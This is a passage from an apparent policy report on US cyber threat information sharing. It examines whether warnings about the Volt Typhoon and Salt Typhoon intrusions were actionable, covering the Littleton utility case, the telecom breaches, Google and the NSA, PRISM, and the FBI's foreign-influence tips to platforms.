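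Internet addresses were also of little help in spotting the hackers, who sent their traffic through hijacked routers in homes and small offices, often in the same area as the victim. To a company's security software, the connection could look like an employee working from home. The May 2023 advisory, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre also published, listed file names and other indicators of compromise, but the agencies warned that many of these traces could come from harmless activity.

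The agencies published hunting guidance, which explains how to search a network for an intruder who has not set off an alarm. They told defenders to check Windows logs for signs that someone had copied the password file, question any new rule that forwarded traffic to another machine, and investigate whenever someone erased a log. Defenders then have to judge whether a colleague had a good reason for the activity, which requires knowing what is normal on that network.

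Many companies could not follow this guidance. Windows did not record some of the relevant commands unless an administrator had changed the default settings, so a company that turned on better logging after reading the advisory still could not search for commands run before then. In 2024 the agencies acknowledged that many organizations had no record of normal activity for comparison. Some victims were small organizations with limited security skills, which were probably the least able to follow the guidance.

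Distributing the advisory was much easier. CISA's Masse emailed news of it to an Oregon mailing list the day it was published (Masse, 2023, *U.S. and International Partners Release Advisory on PRC State-Sponsored Malicious Cyber Activity*). The American Hospital Association posted the advisory two days later.

### Notifications, routers and a second advisory

Microsoft also contacted the customers that the hackers had targeted or compromised. The FBI notified victims separately, and in November 2023 it told a utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, that the utility was one of about 200 victims. At a January 2024 hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, a speaker said the hackers had accessed the systems of about two dozen "critical entities." The lower number may have been out of date, or the FBI may have counted organizations that the hackers attacked but did not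 enter.

In December 2023 Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the telecommunications company Lumen, described a network of infected routers called the KV Botnet that hid the traffic of Volt Typhoon and other Chinese groups. Lumen also shared intelligence with US agencies, according to its *KV-botnet*. That month the FBI, with a court's permission, deleted the malware from hundreds of American routers and blocked their contact with the machines that controlled them. The Justice Department announced the operation on January 31, 2024, in *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*.

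Most of the routers were old Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security fixes. The FBI notified their owners, and where it could not find contact details, it asked internet providers to pass on the message. The notice mattered because restarting a router undid the FBI's block and left the router open to reinfection, so the owner needed to replace it.

The operation slowed the hackers but did not stop them. They soon set up new servers, and the security firm SecurityScorecard saw them moving traffic through routers in New Caledonia in September 2024, according to Axios' *China's Volt Typhoon shows signs of returning* (2024).

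CISA (2024) released the second joint advisory on February 7, 2024, with a separate guide to detecting hackers who "live off the land", meaning they use tools already present in a victim's network. The advisory drew mainly on what CISA and companies had learned while helping victims, according to the Transportation Security Administration, a co-author (TSA, 2024), so victims who let investigators into their networks helped to warn others.

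The agencies advised anyone who found the hackers on their network to assume the hackers had every password, disconnect the network from the internet and reset all accounts. Walter said that after the advisory, owners of critical infrastructure contacted the agencies to report that they had found Volt Typhoon and to ask for help. This is the best public evidence that either advisory led companies to act, although Walter did not say how many had contacted the agencies.

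### The call to Littleton

Littleton is a town of about 10,000 people, 30 miles northwest of Boston. Its Electric Light and Water Department has no power plants and is not part of the high-voltage grid. Tim Haugh, a former NSA director, said in CBS News' *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing* that an attack on such a town could distract the United States during a conflict in the Pacific.

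The hackers entered the utility's network in February 2023 through a flaw in its firewall. In Boston 25 News' *Targeting American Utilities*, general manager Nick Lawler called it a zero-day, a flaw exploited before a fix is available. But the American Public Power Association, the trade group for community-owned utilities, reports that an outside contractor had not finished installing a fix. Both accounts could be right if the firewall's maker released the fix after the hackers got in.

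The FBI called on a Friday afternoon in the week before Thanksgiving, which would be November 17. According to the association, the caller told Lawler that Chinese hackers had broken in and asked him to click on a link sent to his personal email address. Lawler thought it sounded like a scam. He wrote down the agent's name and called the local FBI office himself, but still had doubts afterward. The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility’s systems for 10 months* says the FBI called the assistant general manager, David Ketchen, so the bureau may have contacted both men.

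The FBI may have chosen a personal email address because the hackers could have been reading the utility's email. But Volt Typhoon had also targeted the personal email of network staff at other victims, so an employee who knew about the group would have had good reason not to click a link sent there.

On Monday, agents from the FBI and CISA arrived at Lawler's office. When they left, he first called Adrienne Lotto, the association's head of grid security, to ask how serious the matter was. A month or two earlier, the utility had begun installing sensors on its control systems under a program run by the association and the Energy Department. The sensors helped confirm the intrusion and showed where the hackers were going. Lawler said it "became real for us" when they saw the activity logs.

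With Lawler's permission, the investigators left the hackers in the network for about another month and watched them to learn how they worked. The network remained vulnerable while they did so, though CBS News reports that the hackers never gained control of the utility's operations. The agencies could use what they learned to help other victims, but Littleton bore the risk. The February 2024 advisory allows for this choice, suggesting that a victim who does not want to alert an intruder can limit what the stolen accounts can do.

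Dragos, the security firm that supplied the sensors, found that the hackers had been in the network for more than 300 days, according to SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days*. Even if they entered on February 1, only 289 days had passed when the FBI called, so Dragos's total probably includes at least part of the month in which officials watched.

The hackers took information about operating procedures and the layout of the electrical grid, but no sensitive customer data. Littleton rebuilt its network from scratch with CISA's help, at a cost of more than $50,000. Anyone with an administrator's password could reach everything on the old network, so the new one keeps its most important parts separate.

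Lawler now advises other managers to get to know their regional FBI office before an incident. He said the utility had verified the agents within a week, but that with existing relationships "we would have been able to react even quicker". He is surely right, but a quicker reaction would have shortened the hackers' ten-month stay by a few days at most, because nearly all of that time was the nine months before the call and the month of watching. A few days would matter far more if hackers were about to shut off the water.

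It is hard to know how typical Littleton was. CBS News found no other utility willing to talk about being hacked by China.

### Were the warnings actionable?

The May 2023 advisory meets only part of the five-question test.

The May 2023 advisory described the hackers' methods without naming victims, so it was not specific to any recipient. Managers could share it with any engineer or contractor. It came late but could still have helped the utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, where the hackers had been in the network for about three months. If the utility had found and removed the hackers that May, their stay would have been about six months shorter.

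There is no sign that Littleton searched for the hackers. The utility had no sensors on its control systems at the time, and Lawler has said it lacks the staff to build a secure network by itself. Some other companies did find the hackers after the 2024 advisory, according to Walter. Standing channels probably helped the NSA and Microsoft prepare the 2023 advisory, but readers could get it without one.

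The FBI's call to Littleton worked better. The FBI told the utility that hackers were in its network, and the manager who received the warning was free to discuss it with his staff and his trade association. The warning came too late to keep the hackers out, and perhaps too late to protect the documents, but the hackers had not yet disrupted anything. Littleton then removed them and rebuilt its network, which it is unlikely to have done that winter without the FBI. The sensors might eventually have exposed the intrusion, but nobody had acted on them before the call.

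The call was therefore an actionable warning, but it did not come through a standing liaison. Lawler did not know the agent, and the FBI overcame his doubts by sending people to his office after the weekend. By contrast, after the bureau called the Democratic National Committee in 2015, its agent did not meet the IT staff for about four months. The visit to Littleton suggests that prompt help in person can do much to make up for the lack of an existing relationship, but such visits would be difficult to repeat quickly at 200 organizations.

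Lawler did have a standing relationship with his trade association, and he trusted it to tell him whether the threat was serious. The FBI cannot get to know every small utility, but it might reach more of them if a trade association they already trust vouched for its agents.

### Did the campaign fail?

Walter told the July 2025 conference that the hackers had wanted to stay hidden in American networks until they needed to disrupt them, and that they had "really failed". Brett Leatherman, the FBI's cyber chief, made a more modest claim. He said that publicity had forced the hackers to give up methods that worked and find new ones, but that the United States was "never going to dismantle" the Chinese government's hacking operations.

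Walter's claim was too strong even for the period it covered, since the hackers had stayed hidden in some networks for at least five years. Later evidence also counts against it. In December 2025, Zachary Tudor of the Idaho National Laboratory told Congress that Chinese hackers were "pre-positioned" to attack the electric grid (The Washington Times, 2025). In April 2026, CISA and foreign agencies warned that groups such as Volt Typhoon were using hijacked home and office devices to spy and steal data (Bloomberg Government, *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices*, 2026). *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the campaign from mid-2021 to the present.

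The most detailed evidence came from Black Lotus Labs in October 2026. Its researchers found that since late 2023, Volt Typhoon had been hiding its traffic with a second system, which they call Silent Train. The group was therefore already using Silent Train when the FBI cleaned the routers, and relied on it more heavily afterward, according to *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026). The group also used it throughout 2025, when Walter declared the campaign a failure.

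Silent Train is a series of short-lived chains of hijacked devices. The hackers can build a new chain in less than two minutes, use it for about four hours on average and then erase the traces. Michael Horka, the lead researcher, said this makes it hard to disrupt because "there isn't one network to take down".

Black Lotus Labs has notified hundreds of victims, including telecommunications companies, defense contractors and organizations in the water and energy sectors. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* that the operation also affected Energy Department facilities. The number of notifications does not show how many victims are still compromised, and Horka cautioned that the team had not seen all of the group's activity.

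The agencies and companies exposed some of the group's footholds and made its work harder, so Leatherman's version is accurate. But the hackers changed their methods and kept breaking in, which contradicts Walter's version.

Silent Train also makes indicators of compromise even less useful than they were in 2023. Even if an agency released a warning within hours, the hackers might already have stopped using the address it listed. A company could still search its old logs for that address to learn whether the hackers had visited, but it would need to recognize their behavior to catch them during a visit.

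## Why did close ties with telecom companies not stop Salt Typhoon?

Salt Typhoon, another hacking group backed by the Chinese government, spied on Americans through their phone and internet companies. It broke into at least nine US carriers, including AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. Unlike the small utility in Littleton, these were large companies that had worked with the federal government for decades, yet the hackers went unnoticed for a year or more.

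The Salt Typhoon hackers mostly stole call records, which show when, where and with whom customers communicated but not what they said. Many of the affected customers were around Washington, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The hackers also took call audio and the content of texts from a much smaller group, mainly people in government and politics. Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* lists 2024 election candidates Donald Trump, JD Vance and Kamala Harris among the reported targets.

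The hackers also got into the systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. A 1994 law requires carriers to build networks that allow these wiretaps, as Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* (2025) explains. Nextgov/FCW's *White House convened telecom leaders as details of Chinese espionage hack unfold* (2024) cites a New York Times report that the hackers had accessed nearly all the phone numbers the Justice Department was tracking this way. China could use such a list to work out which of its spies the United States had discovered. A Chinese embassy spokesperson called the US allegations "disinformation".

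### What the ties consisted of

Executives from AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and Lumen sit on the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which has advised presidents for about 40 years. The committee met on November 14, 2024, the day after the FBI and CISA publicly described a "broad and significant" spying campaign against carriers. The minutes (NSTAC, 2025) cover quantum-resistant encryption, security labels for household devices and cloud security, but not Salt Typhoon.

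Reporters attended the meeting, so members may have discussed the hackers privately. But the committee, like the NSA's Enduring Security Framework, works mainly on long-term questions. An executive can meet White House officials several times a year while the company's engineers never receive a threat report.

CISA is responsible for helping the communications sector and seven others manage their risks. People familiar with its partnership with carriers disagree about whether it has improved or worsened. In CyberScoop's *'Whatever we did was not enough'*, a former official said carriers were angry about how far the partnership had "degraded over the last eight years". Dave DeWalt, a member of the advisory committee, said it had improved.

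Agencies may also have trusted the carriers too much. The former official who described the carriers' anger also said the government had worried more about hospitals and schools because it considered telecommunications companies relatively good at security. The Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025) similarly found that emergency planning seemed to treat telecommunications mainly as a service other industries need and to focus less on attacks on the carriers themselves.

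### Who knew what, and when

Most of the dates below come from officials' statements. The dates for Microsoft's warnings and the Wall Street Journal article come from press reports.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Date not public | CISA finds the hackers on federal networks |
| Late spring 2024 | The FBI begins investigating break-ins at carriers |
| Summer 2024 | Microsoft begins warning carriers |
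| September 2024 | The Wall Street Journal reports the campaign; by late September, agencies are notifying victims daily |
| October 25, 2024 | The FBI and CISA make their first public statement |
| November 22, 2024 | The White House briefs telecom executives |
| December 3, 2024 | Agencies publish a guide to securing carriers' networks |
| December 27, 2024 | The White House announces a ninth US victim |
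| August 2025 | The FBI says it has notified at least 600 organizations |

CISA noticed the hackers before anyone understood what they were doing. Jen Easterly, then the agency's director, said in January 2025 that its staff had seen them on federal networks and considered the activity a separate campaign, according to ID Tech Wire. The discovery allowed law enforcement to seek access to servers the hackers rented. Tips from companies then helped investigators connect the activity to the carriers. The date of CISA's first sighting would show how long the government had evidence of the hackers before it warned the carriers.

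Accounts conflict on when the carriers learned of Salt Typhoon. Microsoft reportedly began warning them in the summer, but CyberScoop reports that some of the largest carriers first heard of it from the Wall Street Journal. Both could be true if Microsoft warned only some companies, or told them about an intrusion without linking it to a wider campaign. A CISA official said the agency was "certainly apologetic" about how companies had found out, but said the government had to check its facts before notifying a victim.

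About four months passed between the start of the FBI's investigation and the daily notifications in late September. It is unclear how much of that time agencies spent identifying victims and how much they spent protecting the investigation or getting intelligence released.

The CISA official also said that "none of these victims detected this activity". T-Mobile seems to be a partial exception. Its security staff spent months looking for suspicious activity in 2024 and found a compromised system at a data center in Bellevue, Washington. The security chief, Jeff Simon, and three colleagues cut the system's cable to shut the hackers out, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). T-Mobile largely avoided a wider breach, but it may have started looking because of an outside warning.

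On November 22, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and Anne Neuberger, his deputy for cybersecurity, met telecom executives "to share intelligence" and hear how the government could help them, according to the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Executives* (2024). The meeting came about two months after the Journal's article, too late to keep the hackers out, though it could help the companies remove them.

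The December 3 guide came from US agencies and their counterparts in Australia, Canada and New Zealand. It told engineers to investigate unexpected changes to routers, collect logs in one secure place and manage equipment through a separate network, according to Computer Weekly's *US updates telco security guidance after mass Chinese hack*. It also covered features of Cisco devices that the hackers had exploited. Some of the advice was very basic, such as changing default passwords. When officials released the guide, they said the hackers had not yet been removed from any compromised network.

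### How many organizations did the agencies notify?

The FBI led the notifications, while CISA contacted some companies it already worked with. By December 2024 the agencies had told hundreds of organizations that the hackers might have compromised them, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Hundreds of organizations were notified of potential Salt Typhoon compromise* (2024).

In August 2025, the FBI said the hackers had shown interest in the systems of at least 600 organizations, which is not a count of breaches. The Daily Herald's *FBI warns Chinese hacking campaign has expanded, reaching 80 countries* reports that the bureau also said the campaign had hit at least 200 American organizations. The targeted industries included hotels and transport. Neither figure shows how long victims typically waited to be notified.

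How victims were notified depended on what the hackers had taken. The FBI contacted people whose calls or texts had been intercepted, and had notified about 150 targets by November 2024, according to Senator Mark Warner. *FBI tells telecom firms to boost network security* (Klepper, 2024) reports that officials left it to the carriers to tell the much larger group whose call records the hackers had taken. CyberScoop puts the total number of people affected at more than 1 million.

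The likely victims included more than telephone companies. Route Fifty's *US agencies assessed Chinese telecom hackers likely hit data center* (2025) names the internet provider Comcast and the data center company Digital Realty among them. Neither company answered requests for comment, and CISA would not discuss individual companies, so outsiders cannot tell whether either was warned.

Carriers that did hear from the government sometimes heard from too many officials. An industry source told CyberScoop that agencies behaved like "puppies piling on", and that companies were "yelled at" for briefing one agency but not another. The calls took up the time of people trying to remove the hackers. A standing liaison with one agreed contact on each side could have reduced the problem, but only if the other agencies had been willing to use it.

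### Why did the hackers get in and stay in?

Poor basic security is the best-supported explanation for how Salt Typhoon got in. Officials saw no new techniques. Some of the flaws the hackers exploited dated from 2018, and many carriers had never installed the publicly available fixes, so a secret warning would have added little. One provider protected a management system with a simple numeric password. At another, Neuberger told reporters, a single administrator account could reach more than 100,000 routers (The Record, *US adds 9th telecom company to list of known Salt Typhoon targets*).

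Carriers' networks are unusually hard to secure. Many carriers grew by buying other companies and inherited their old equipment, according to CyberScoop's *A house full of open windows*. That helps explain why a carrier might overlook an old router, but it does little to justify using a numeric password.

Missing records help explain why the hackers stayed so long. Many of the breached systems did not log enough activity to show what an intruder had done, and the hackers erased some of the existing logs. The agencies could not easily fill this gap, because US law bars the NSA from accessing American networks and the hackers sent their traffic through hijacked devices inside the United States. Laura Galante, who led the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center until January 2025, said the hackers understood that US authorities are "much harder to use" there. Even a good liaison would have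 had little information to combine, because neither the carriers nor the agencies could see much of what the hackers were doing.

Some critics put more blame on late or vague intelligence. Jamil Jaffer, a former member of the government's Cyber Safety Review Board, said not acting on CISA's discovery was "a massive, massive failure". A former official said CISA's earlier warnings about the flaws were too vague and did not focus on telecommunications. But Galante said agencies had identified equipment in carriers' networks that hackers often compromised, and had shared intelligence with smaller groups. Both accounts are plausible, because a carrier could know that a type of switch was at risk without knowing that anyone had broken into its own.

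Faster notification would probably have saved only a few months. Officials first estimated that the hackers had gone undetected for one to two years, and the FBI later traced the intrusions back to at least 2019. Even if the agencies had warned every carrier on the day the FBI opened its investigation, the warnings would have come only about four months before the daily notifications in September. Those months still mattered because they covered much of a presidential campaign in which the hackers were targeting the candidates' phones.

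In June 2022, a report commissioned by CISA found "major structural vulnerabilities" in US phone networks. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that CISA kept the report from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publishing it in 2022 could have prevented the hacks, because Congress would have had time to impose security standards on carriers. CISA replied that it had worked with carriers "before, during and after" the incident (*CISA Plans to Release 2022 Report on US Telecom Vulnerabilities*, Communications Daily, 2025).

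Wyden's claim is too strong. The report covered weaknesses in SS7, an old system that phone networks use to route calls and texts between them. Former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used SS7 for some early reconnaissance but not to get into US networks. New standards might have made carriers fix other weaknesses, but Congress would have had to pass them and carriers would have had to comply within about two years, because some hackers were already inside by then.

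British officials told Neuberger that their telecom security rules might not have prevented the attack, but that they would have found and contained it faster. That is a more believable case for regulation, although a former US official pointed out that companies in heavily regulated industries also get hacked.

Some companies may also have avoided looking. Route Fifty reports that outside lawyers for two major carriers told staff not to search for Salt Typhoon. The lawyers may have feared that finding the hackers would oblige the companies to tell regulators or investors. The 2015 information-sharing act does not require companies to look for an attack.

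Cooperation seems to have helped with the cleanup. An FBI official said in December 2024 that the companies that had worked with the government longest were "the furthest along in kicking the actors off their networks". But those companies may have made more progress simply because they had started earlier.

### Which warnings could carriers act on?

The agencies' warnings fall into three groups, and the five questions give different answers for each.

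| Question | Advisories before the discovery | Notifications in 2024 | Guides to finding the hackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to the recipient? | No | Yes | To the industry, not the company |
| In time to limit harm? | Probably, for some carriers | Only further theft | Only further theft |
| Shareable with those who had to act? | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Did it lead to a change? | Often not | Yes, at some carriers | Yes, at one carrier or more |
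| Did a standing channel carry it? | Readers did not need one | Sometimes | Unclear |

The clearest success came from government guidance on finding the hackers and securing networks. On December 4, 2024, Neuberger said that the hackers had affected at least eight US telecom companies, according to *White House says at least 8 U.S. telecom firms* (Madhani, 2024). A ninth company then reviewed the guidance and discovered that it was also a victim. The company could act on the guidance even though it arrived too late to prevent the break-in and did not name the company.

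The FBI's notifications could also limit further theft, because the hackers were still inside the carriers' networks. But the notifications came late, and a carrier that had first learned of the campaign from a newspaper already had reason to investigate before the FBI called to confirm the problem.

Public guidance seems to have had less effect than the agencies hoped. The security firm Censys counted internet-facing devices of four types that Salt Typhoon was thought to have exploited, and found that the number fell by only 25% in the six months after October 2024. More than 200,000 remained, mostly in the United States. Not all of them were vulnerable, and many probably belonged to organizations other than carriers.

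Defenders also had to wait for technical detail. Silas Cutler, a researcher at Censys, complained in 2025 that there were too few indicators of compromise to search for the group reliably. In August 2025, almost a year after the campaign became public, the US and its allies published a much longer advisory, which the telecom security expert Marc Rogers called a "useful, actionable hunt guide". Even then, the agencies did not know how the hackers had first got into many of the networks, according to Perkins Coie's *Salt Typhoon Cyberattacks*.

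### An inquiry that barely began

The Cyber Safety Review Board examined major cyberattacks, including the conduct of both agencies and companies, somewhat as the National Transportation Safety Board examines plane crashes. By November 2024 it was due to investigate Salt Typhoon, according to GovExec's *DHS issues internal comms guidance amid telecom breach investigation* (2024). The inquiry was delayed and had barely begun when the new Trump administration removed all the board's members in January 2025.

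Jaffer said he would have pushed the board to examine what the government knew, when it knew it and what it did with the information. An independent review could have established when CISA first saw the hackers and why some carriers heard about them so late. The House Homeland Security Committee opened its own inquiry, which included information sharing. Andrew Garbarino, the chair of its cybersecurity subcommittee, said the information given to Congress "was not timely", but he did not know how quickly agencies had told companies.

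It is still unclear whether the hackers are gone. AT&T, Verizon and Lumen said they had removed the hackers or contained the incident. Experts told CyberScoop that such statements describe a single moment and do not rule out a return. Leatherman of the FBI said in August 2025 that the hackers had left hidden ways back in, and that a network that was secure six months earlier might no longer be.

Senator Maria Cantwell asked AT&T and Verizon in June 2025 for documents showing that they had fixed the weaknesses. By December neither had provided any, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Agree U.S. Communications Networks Remain Vulnerable Following Salt Typhoon Hack*. The companies may have had legal or security reasons to refuse, but without the documents, outsiders have only the companies' word that the weaknesses were fixed. In November 2025 the Federal Communications Commission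 withdrew security rules it had introduced after the hacks and chose to rely on voluntary cooperation instead. The commission acknowledged in the same ruling that hackers were still exploiting weaknesses in the networks.

More evidence came out in 2026, but not a full account of the failure. In August, a House committee reported that China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom still had equipment, data center space or network connections in the United States. The government had acted between 2019 and 2022 to bar them from providing telecom services there, but this did not force them to leave, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Beijing Contests House Salt Typhoon Report as Congress Weighs a Wider Cleanup*. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* that one of the carriers' networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. Traffic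 can cross a network without its owner's help, so this does not prove that the Chinese carriers took part. Beijing disputes the committee's findings.

The 2022 report on phone networks became public on November 19, 2026, after the privacy group EPIC sued for it. Carriers and Congress could have used its recommendations four years earlier. The report was unclassified, so CISA did not need an intelligence agency's permission to share them.

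## What happened when agencies dealt directly with large technology platforms?

The carriers that Salt Typhoon broke into mainly needed earlier and clearer warnings. Companies such as Google and Facebook, which hold their users' messages and posts, have also worried that an intelligence agency offering help might want data about those users or want some of the posts removed.

### Google asks the NSA for help

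On January 12, 2010, Google announced that hackers had attacked it the previous month, in an operation it said came from China. The hackers targeted the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. According to International Business Times' *Google, NSA to team up in cyberattack probe*, at least 20 other large companies were also targets. Google said it was notifying other companies and working with the US authorities.

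Three weeks later, The Washington Post reported that the NSA would help Google analyze the attack, though the two had not yet finalized their agreement (Nakashima, 2010, *Google to enlist NSA to help it ward off cyberattacks*). The Post's sources said that the NSA would not look at users' searches or email accounts and that Google would not share proprietary data. Google declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond to questions (Prince, 2010, *Google to Partner with NSA for Cyber-Security*).

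These limits would have addressed users' most obvious fear, but outsiders could not check them. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union objected in *Cybersecurity is Not Your Gig, NSA!* (German, 2010) that the NSA was "mainly a spy agency".

On the day the Post's story appeared, the privacy group EPIC asked the NSA for records of any agreement with Google and any communications about Gmail. The NSA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny having such records, which is known as a Glomar response. EPIC sued, lost, and appealed.

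In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency* (2012), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled that the NSA could refuse to confirm or deny a relationship with Google without first searching its files. A 1959 law exempts the agency from disclosing its activities, and the court held that these include a relationship with "any private company," regardless of who initiated contact. Confirming or denying contact with Google could show whether the NSA had investigated the attack on the company and considered it a threat to government computers. Press reports of a relationship made no difference, because only the NSA itself could officially acknowledge one.

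The court added that companies might hesitate to contact the NSA if a records request could expose them. This concern is sensible, since a company that has just lost data may not want customers to know that it contacted a spy agency. But the same secrecy keeps the public from learning whether the contact helped. For example, Google began encrypting Gmail traffic by default within about a day of announcing the attack. Google had reportedly contacted the NSA immediately after the attack, so the agency could have recommended the change, but Google could also have decided on its own.

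Any help came too late to keep the hackers out. The two sides were still working on an agreement weeks after the attack, which suggests they had no suitable standing liaison.

### PRISM and the loss of trust

In June 2013, The Guardian and The Washington Post published documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had taken from the agency. Some described PRISM, a program through which the NSA obtained emails, chats and files from nine internet companies, including Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook and Apple.

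PRISM relied on a 2008 surveillance law that lets the government order American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each person. The government named an account, such as an email address, and the company had to supply its messages. In one slide, the NSA described the collection as coming directly from the companies' servers. The companies denied giving the agency direct access and said they only obeyed legal orders.

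Technology companies could not refuse national security orders for user data, so they tried to show users how limited their cooperation was. Several went to court for permission to publish the number of orders they received, and in January 2014 the Justice Department agreed to let them publish the numbers in broad ranges.

Another disclosure probably did more harm to voluntary cooperation. In October 2013, the Post reported that the NSA and its British counterpart were secretly tapping the links between Google's and Yahoo's data centers abroad. Both companies encrypted those links. Google was now defending its network against an agency it had reportedly asked for help against foreign spies less than four years earlier. That December, Microsoft's top lawyer compared government snooping to an "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for the most capable hackers.

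Neither the companies nor the agencies published figures on voluntary exchanges, so it is harder to establish how much threat information companies stopped sharing. Some later behavior fits a loss of trust. An FBI lawyer recalled that social media companies seemed to see the bureau as an adversary after the 2016 election, and companies often insisted on a court order before giving it users' data. But they had legal and commercial reasons to do so even without PRISM.

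### What was in an FBI tip?

Before the 2016 election, the FBI mostly contacted social media companies about fraud, terrorism and crimes against children. When Russia's efforts to influence that election became public, the companies asked the bureau what had happened. In the fall of 2017, the FBI created the Foreign Influence Task Force to counter covert Russian campaigns. After the 2018 midterm elections, it expanded the task force's work to cover China, Iran and other countries.

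The first exchanges went badly. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Department of Justice's Efforts to Coordinate Information Sharing* (2024), companies complained that the FBI offered classified information that few of their employees could see and seemed to want only data from them. In 2018, the FBI began giving the companies unclassified tips and asked for nothing in return.

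A tip usually listed IP addresses, email addresses, websites or account names that the FBI had linked to a foreign actor. Much of this information came from other intelligence agencies, one of which had staff at the FBI who helped get its reports released faster. The FBI uploaded the tip to an encrypted file-sharing system and emailed the company a temporary link.

The company investigated the accounts and decided whether they broke its rules, for example by being fake. It could remove the accounts or leave them alone. Sometimes it told the FBI that it had found connected accounts but needed a court order to share the details. The FBI could then obtain one, and the new records might lead to another tip.

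During the 2020 election campaign, a video that appeared to come from the Proud Boys, a far-right American group, threatened voters. After learning that Iranians had made the video, the FBI gave a social media company technical information to help find it. The company found and removed it.

This warning, which came through a standing liaison, was actionable because it identified particular material on one company's platform and staff without clearances could use it. The company removed a video that it might otherwise have taken for an American group's. The published account does not show how many voters had already seen the video, so it is unclear how much harm the removal prevented.

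Companies did not always act on what agencies sent them. In the three months before the 2020 election, one company told the FBI that it had done nothing with a tip. Another removed some of the accounts reported to it and kept the others because they had not broken its rules.

The FBI also met with the companies, usually every quarter. It met each one separately so that staff could discuss problems without competitors in the room. In the three months before the election, it held 29 meetings with 13 companies. Representatives of one company told the inspector general that the FBI's decision to share tips had been a "key trust building moment". All four companies that the auditors interviewed were generally satisfied, but all four received tips regularly. The task force had only occasional contact with fewer than six companies outside the San Francisco area.

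### Six years without written rules

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that neither the department nor the FBI had a specific policy for these exchanges until February 2024, more than six years after the task force began. Officials said they looked at who was behind an account, not what it posted. But the FBI also sometimes passed on the themes it expected foreign actors to promote. On October 13, 2020, it sent ten documents to six companies. Seven concerned Iranian actors, and the material included hashtags they might use. Americans could have used the same hashtags for their own reasons.

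The 2024 policy requires the FBI to have specific, credible facts that tie the activity to a foreign actor with high confidence. The FBI must also tell the company that it does not request or expect any particular action. The inspector general considered this an improvement but noted that the policy was classified, and recommended that the Justice Department explain its procedures to the public and develop a broader strategy for dealing with companies. The department agreed to both recommendations and soon released the procedures, according to Oneindia's *Justice Dept. to Share Foreign Election Threat Intel with Tech Companies*.

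These findings cover only part of what the FBI told platforms. The auditors reviewed messages and meeting records from three months of 2020 and relied on the FBI to supply them all. They did not examine what the bureau told companies about Americans' own posts.

### Murthy v. Missouri

In 2022, Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users sued the Biden administration. They alleged that officials had pressured platforms to suppress posts about Covid-19, the 2020 election and a news report on Hunter Biden's laptop. The case covered far more than the FBI's tips about foreign actors, but it affected those too. In July 2023, a federal judge in Louisiana restricted the FBI's dealings with platforms, and the bureau suspended its regular meetings with them.

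That September, the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld a narrower version of the order. It found that FBI officials had probably violated the First Amendment by coercing platforms into moderating content and encouraging them to change their policies. The court reasoned that a request to remove posts could seem coercive when it came from an agency with power over the platforms, although it did not find the FBI's messages plainly threatening. The Justice Department disagreed, and the Supreme Court put the order on hold in October.

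On June 26, 2024, the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the government in *Murthy v. Missouri*, according to SCOTUSblog. It decided only that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring a claim. To have standing, they needed to show that the defendants had caused their harm or were likely to cause more. The Court accepted that officials had played a role in some moderation decisions. But the platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts and often used their own judgment, so the plaintiffs could not trace particular removals to the government.

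The majority did not decide whether any official had violated the First Amendment, so the ruling does not establish whether the FBI's tips were lawful. Three dissenting justices would have addressed that question. *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!*, from the Louisiana Attorney General's Office, quotes them as calling the government's conduct "blatantly unconstitutional", but the passage is about Covid-19 posts, not foreign influence.

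After the ruling, the Justice Department said the FBI would resume its meetings within weeks. A few months later, on February 5, 2025, Pam Bondi ordered the FBI to disband the task force on her first day as attorney general. The order was on the fourth page of one of 14 policy memos, NBC Connecticut reported. Bondi wrote that the closure would free resources and "end risks of further weaponization and abuses of prosecutorial discretion", according to the Latin Times. The FBI kept its other company channels, such as InfraGard.

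The lawsuit ended in a settlement in March 2026. The *Consent Decree* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and CISA from threatening to punish platforms that refuse to remove protected speech. It lasts ten years but covers only the plaintiffs' own posts on five named platforms. It does not restrict the FBI.

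### When does a warning become coercion?

Critics of these contacts say that because the FBI can investigate a company, even a polite tip may feel like an instruction. The company might remove a lawful post to stay on good terms with the bureau, and the person who posted it might never learn that the government was involved. Under a 1982 Supreme Court precedent, the government can be responsible for a private decision that it coerced or significantly encouraged.

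Foreign campaigns often amplify things that Americans have already said, so a tip about a theme could lead a platform to remove Americans' posts along with the foreign ones. An FBI lawyer told the inspector general that the bureau worked in a "risky legal space". The task force's founding strategy also referred to giving companies "actionable direction", which is hard to reconcile with officials' assurances that they did not tell companies what to do.

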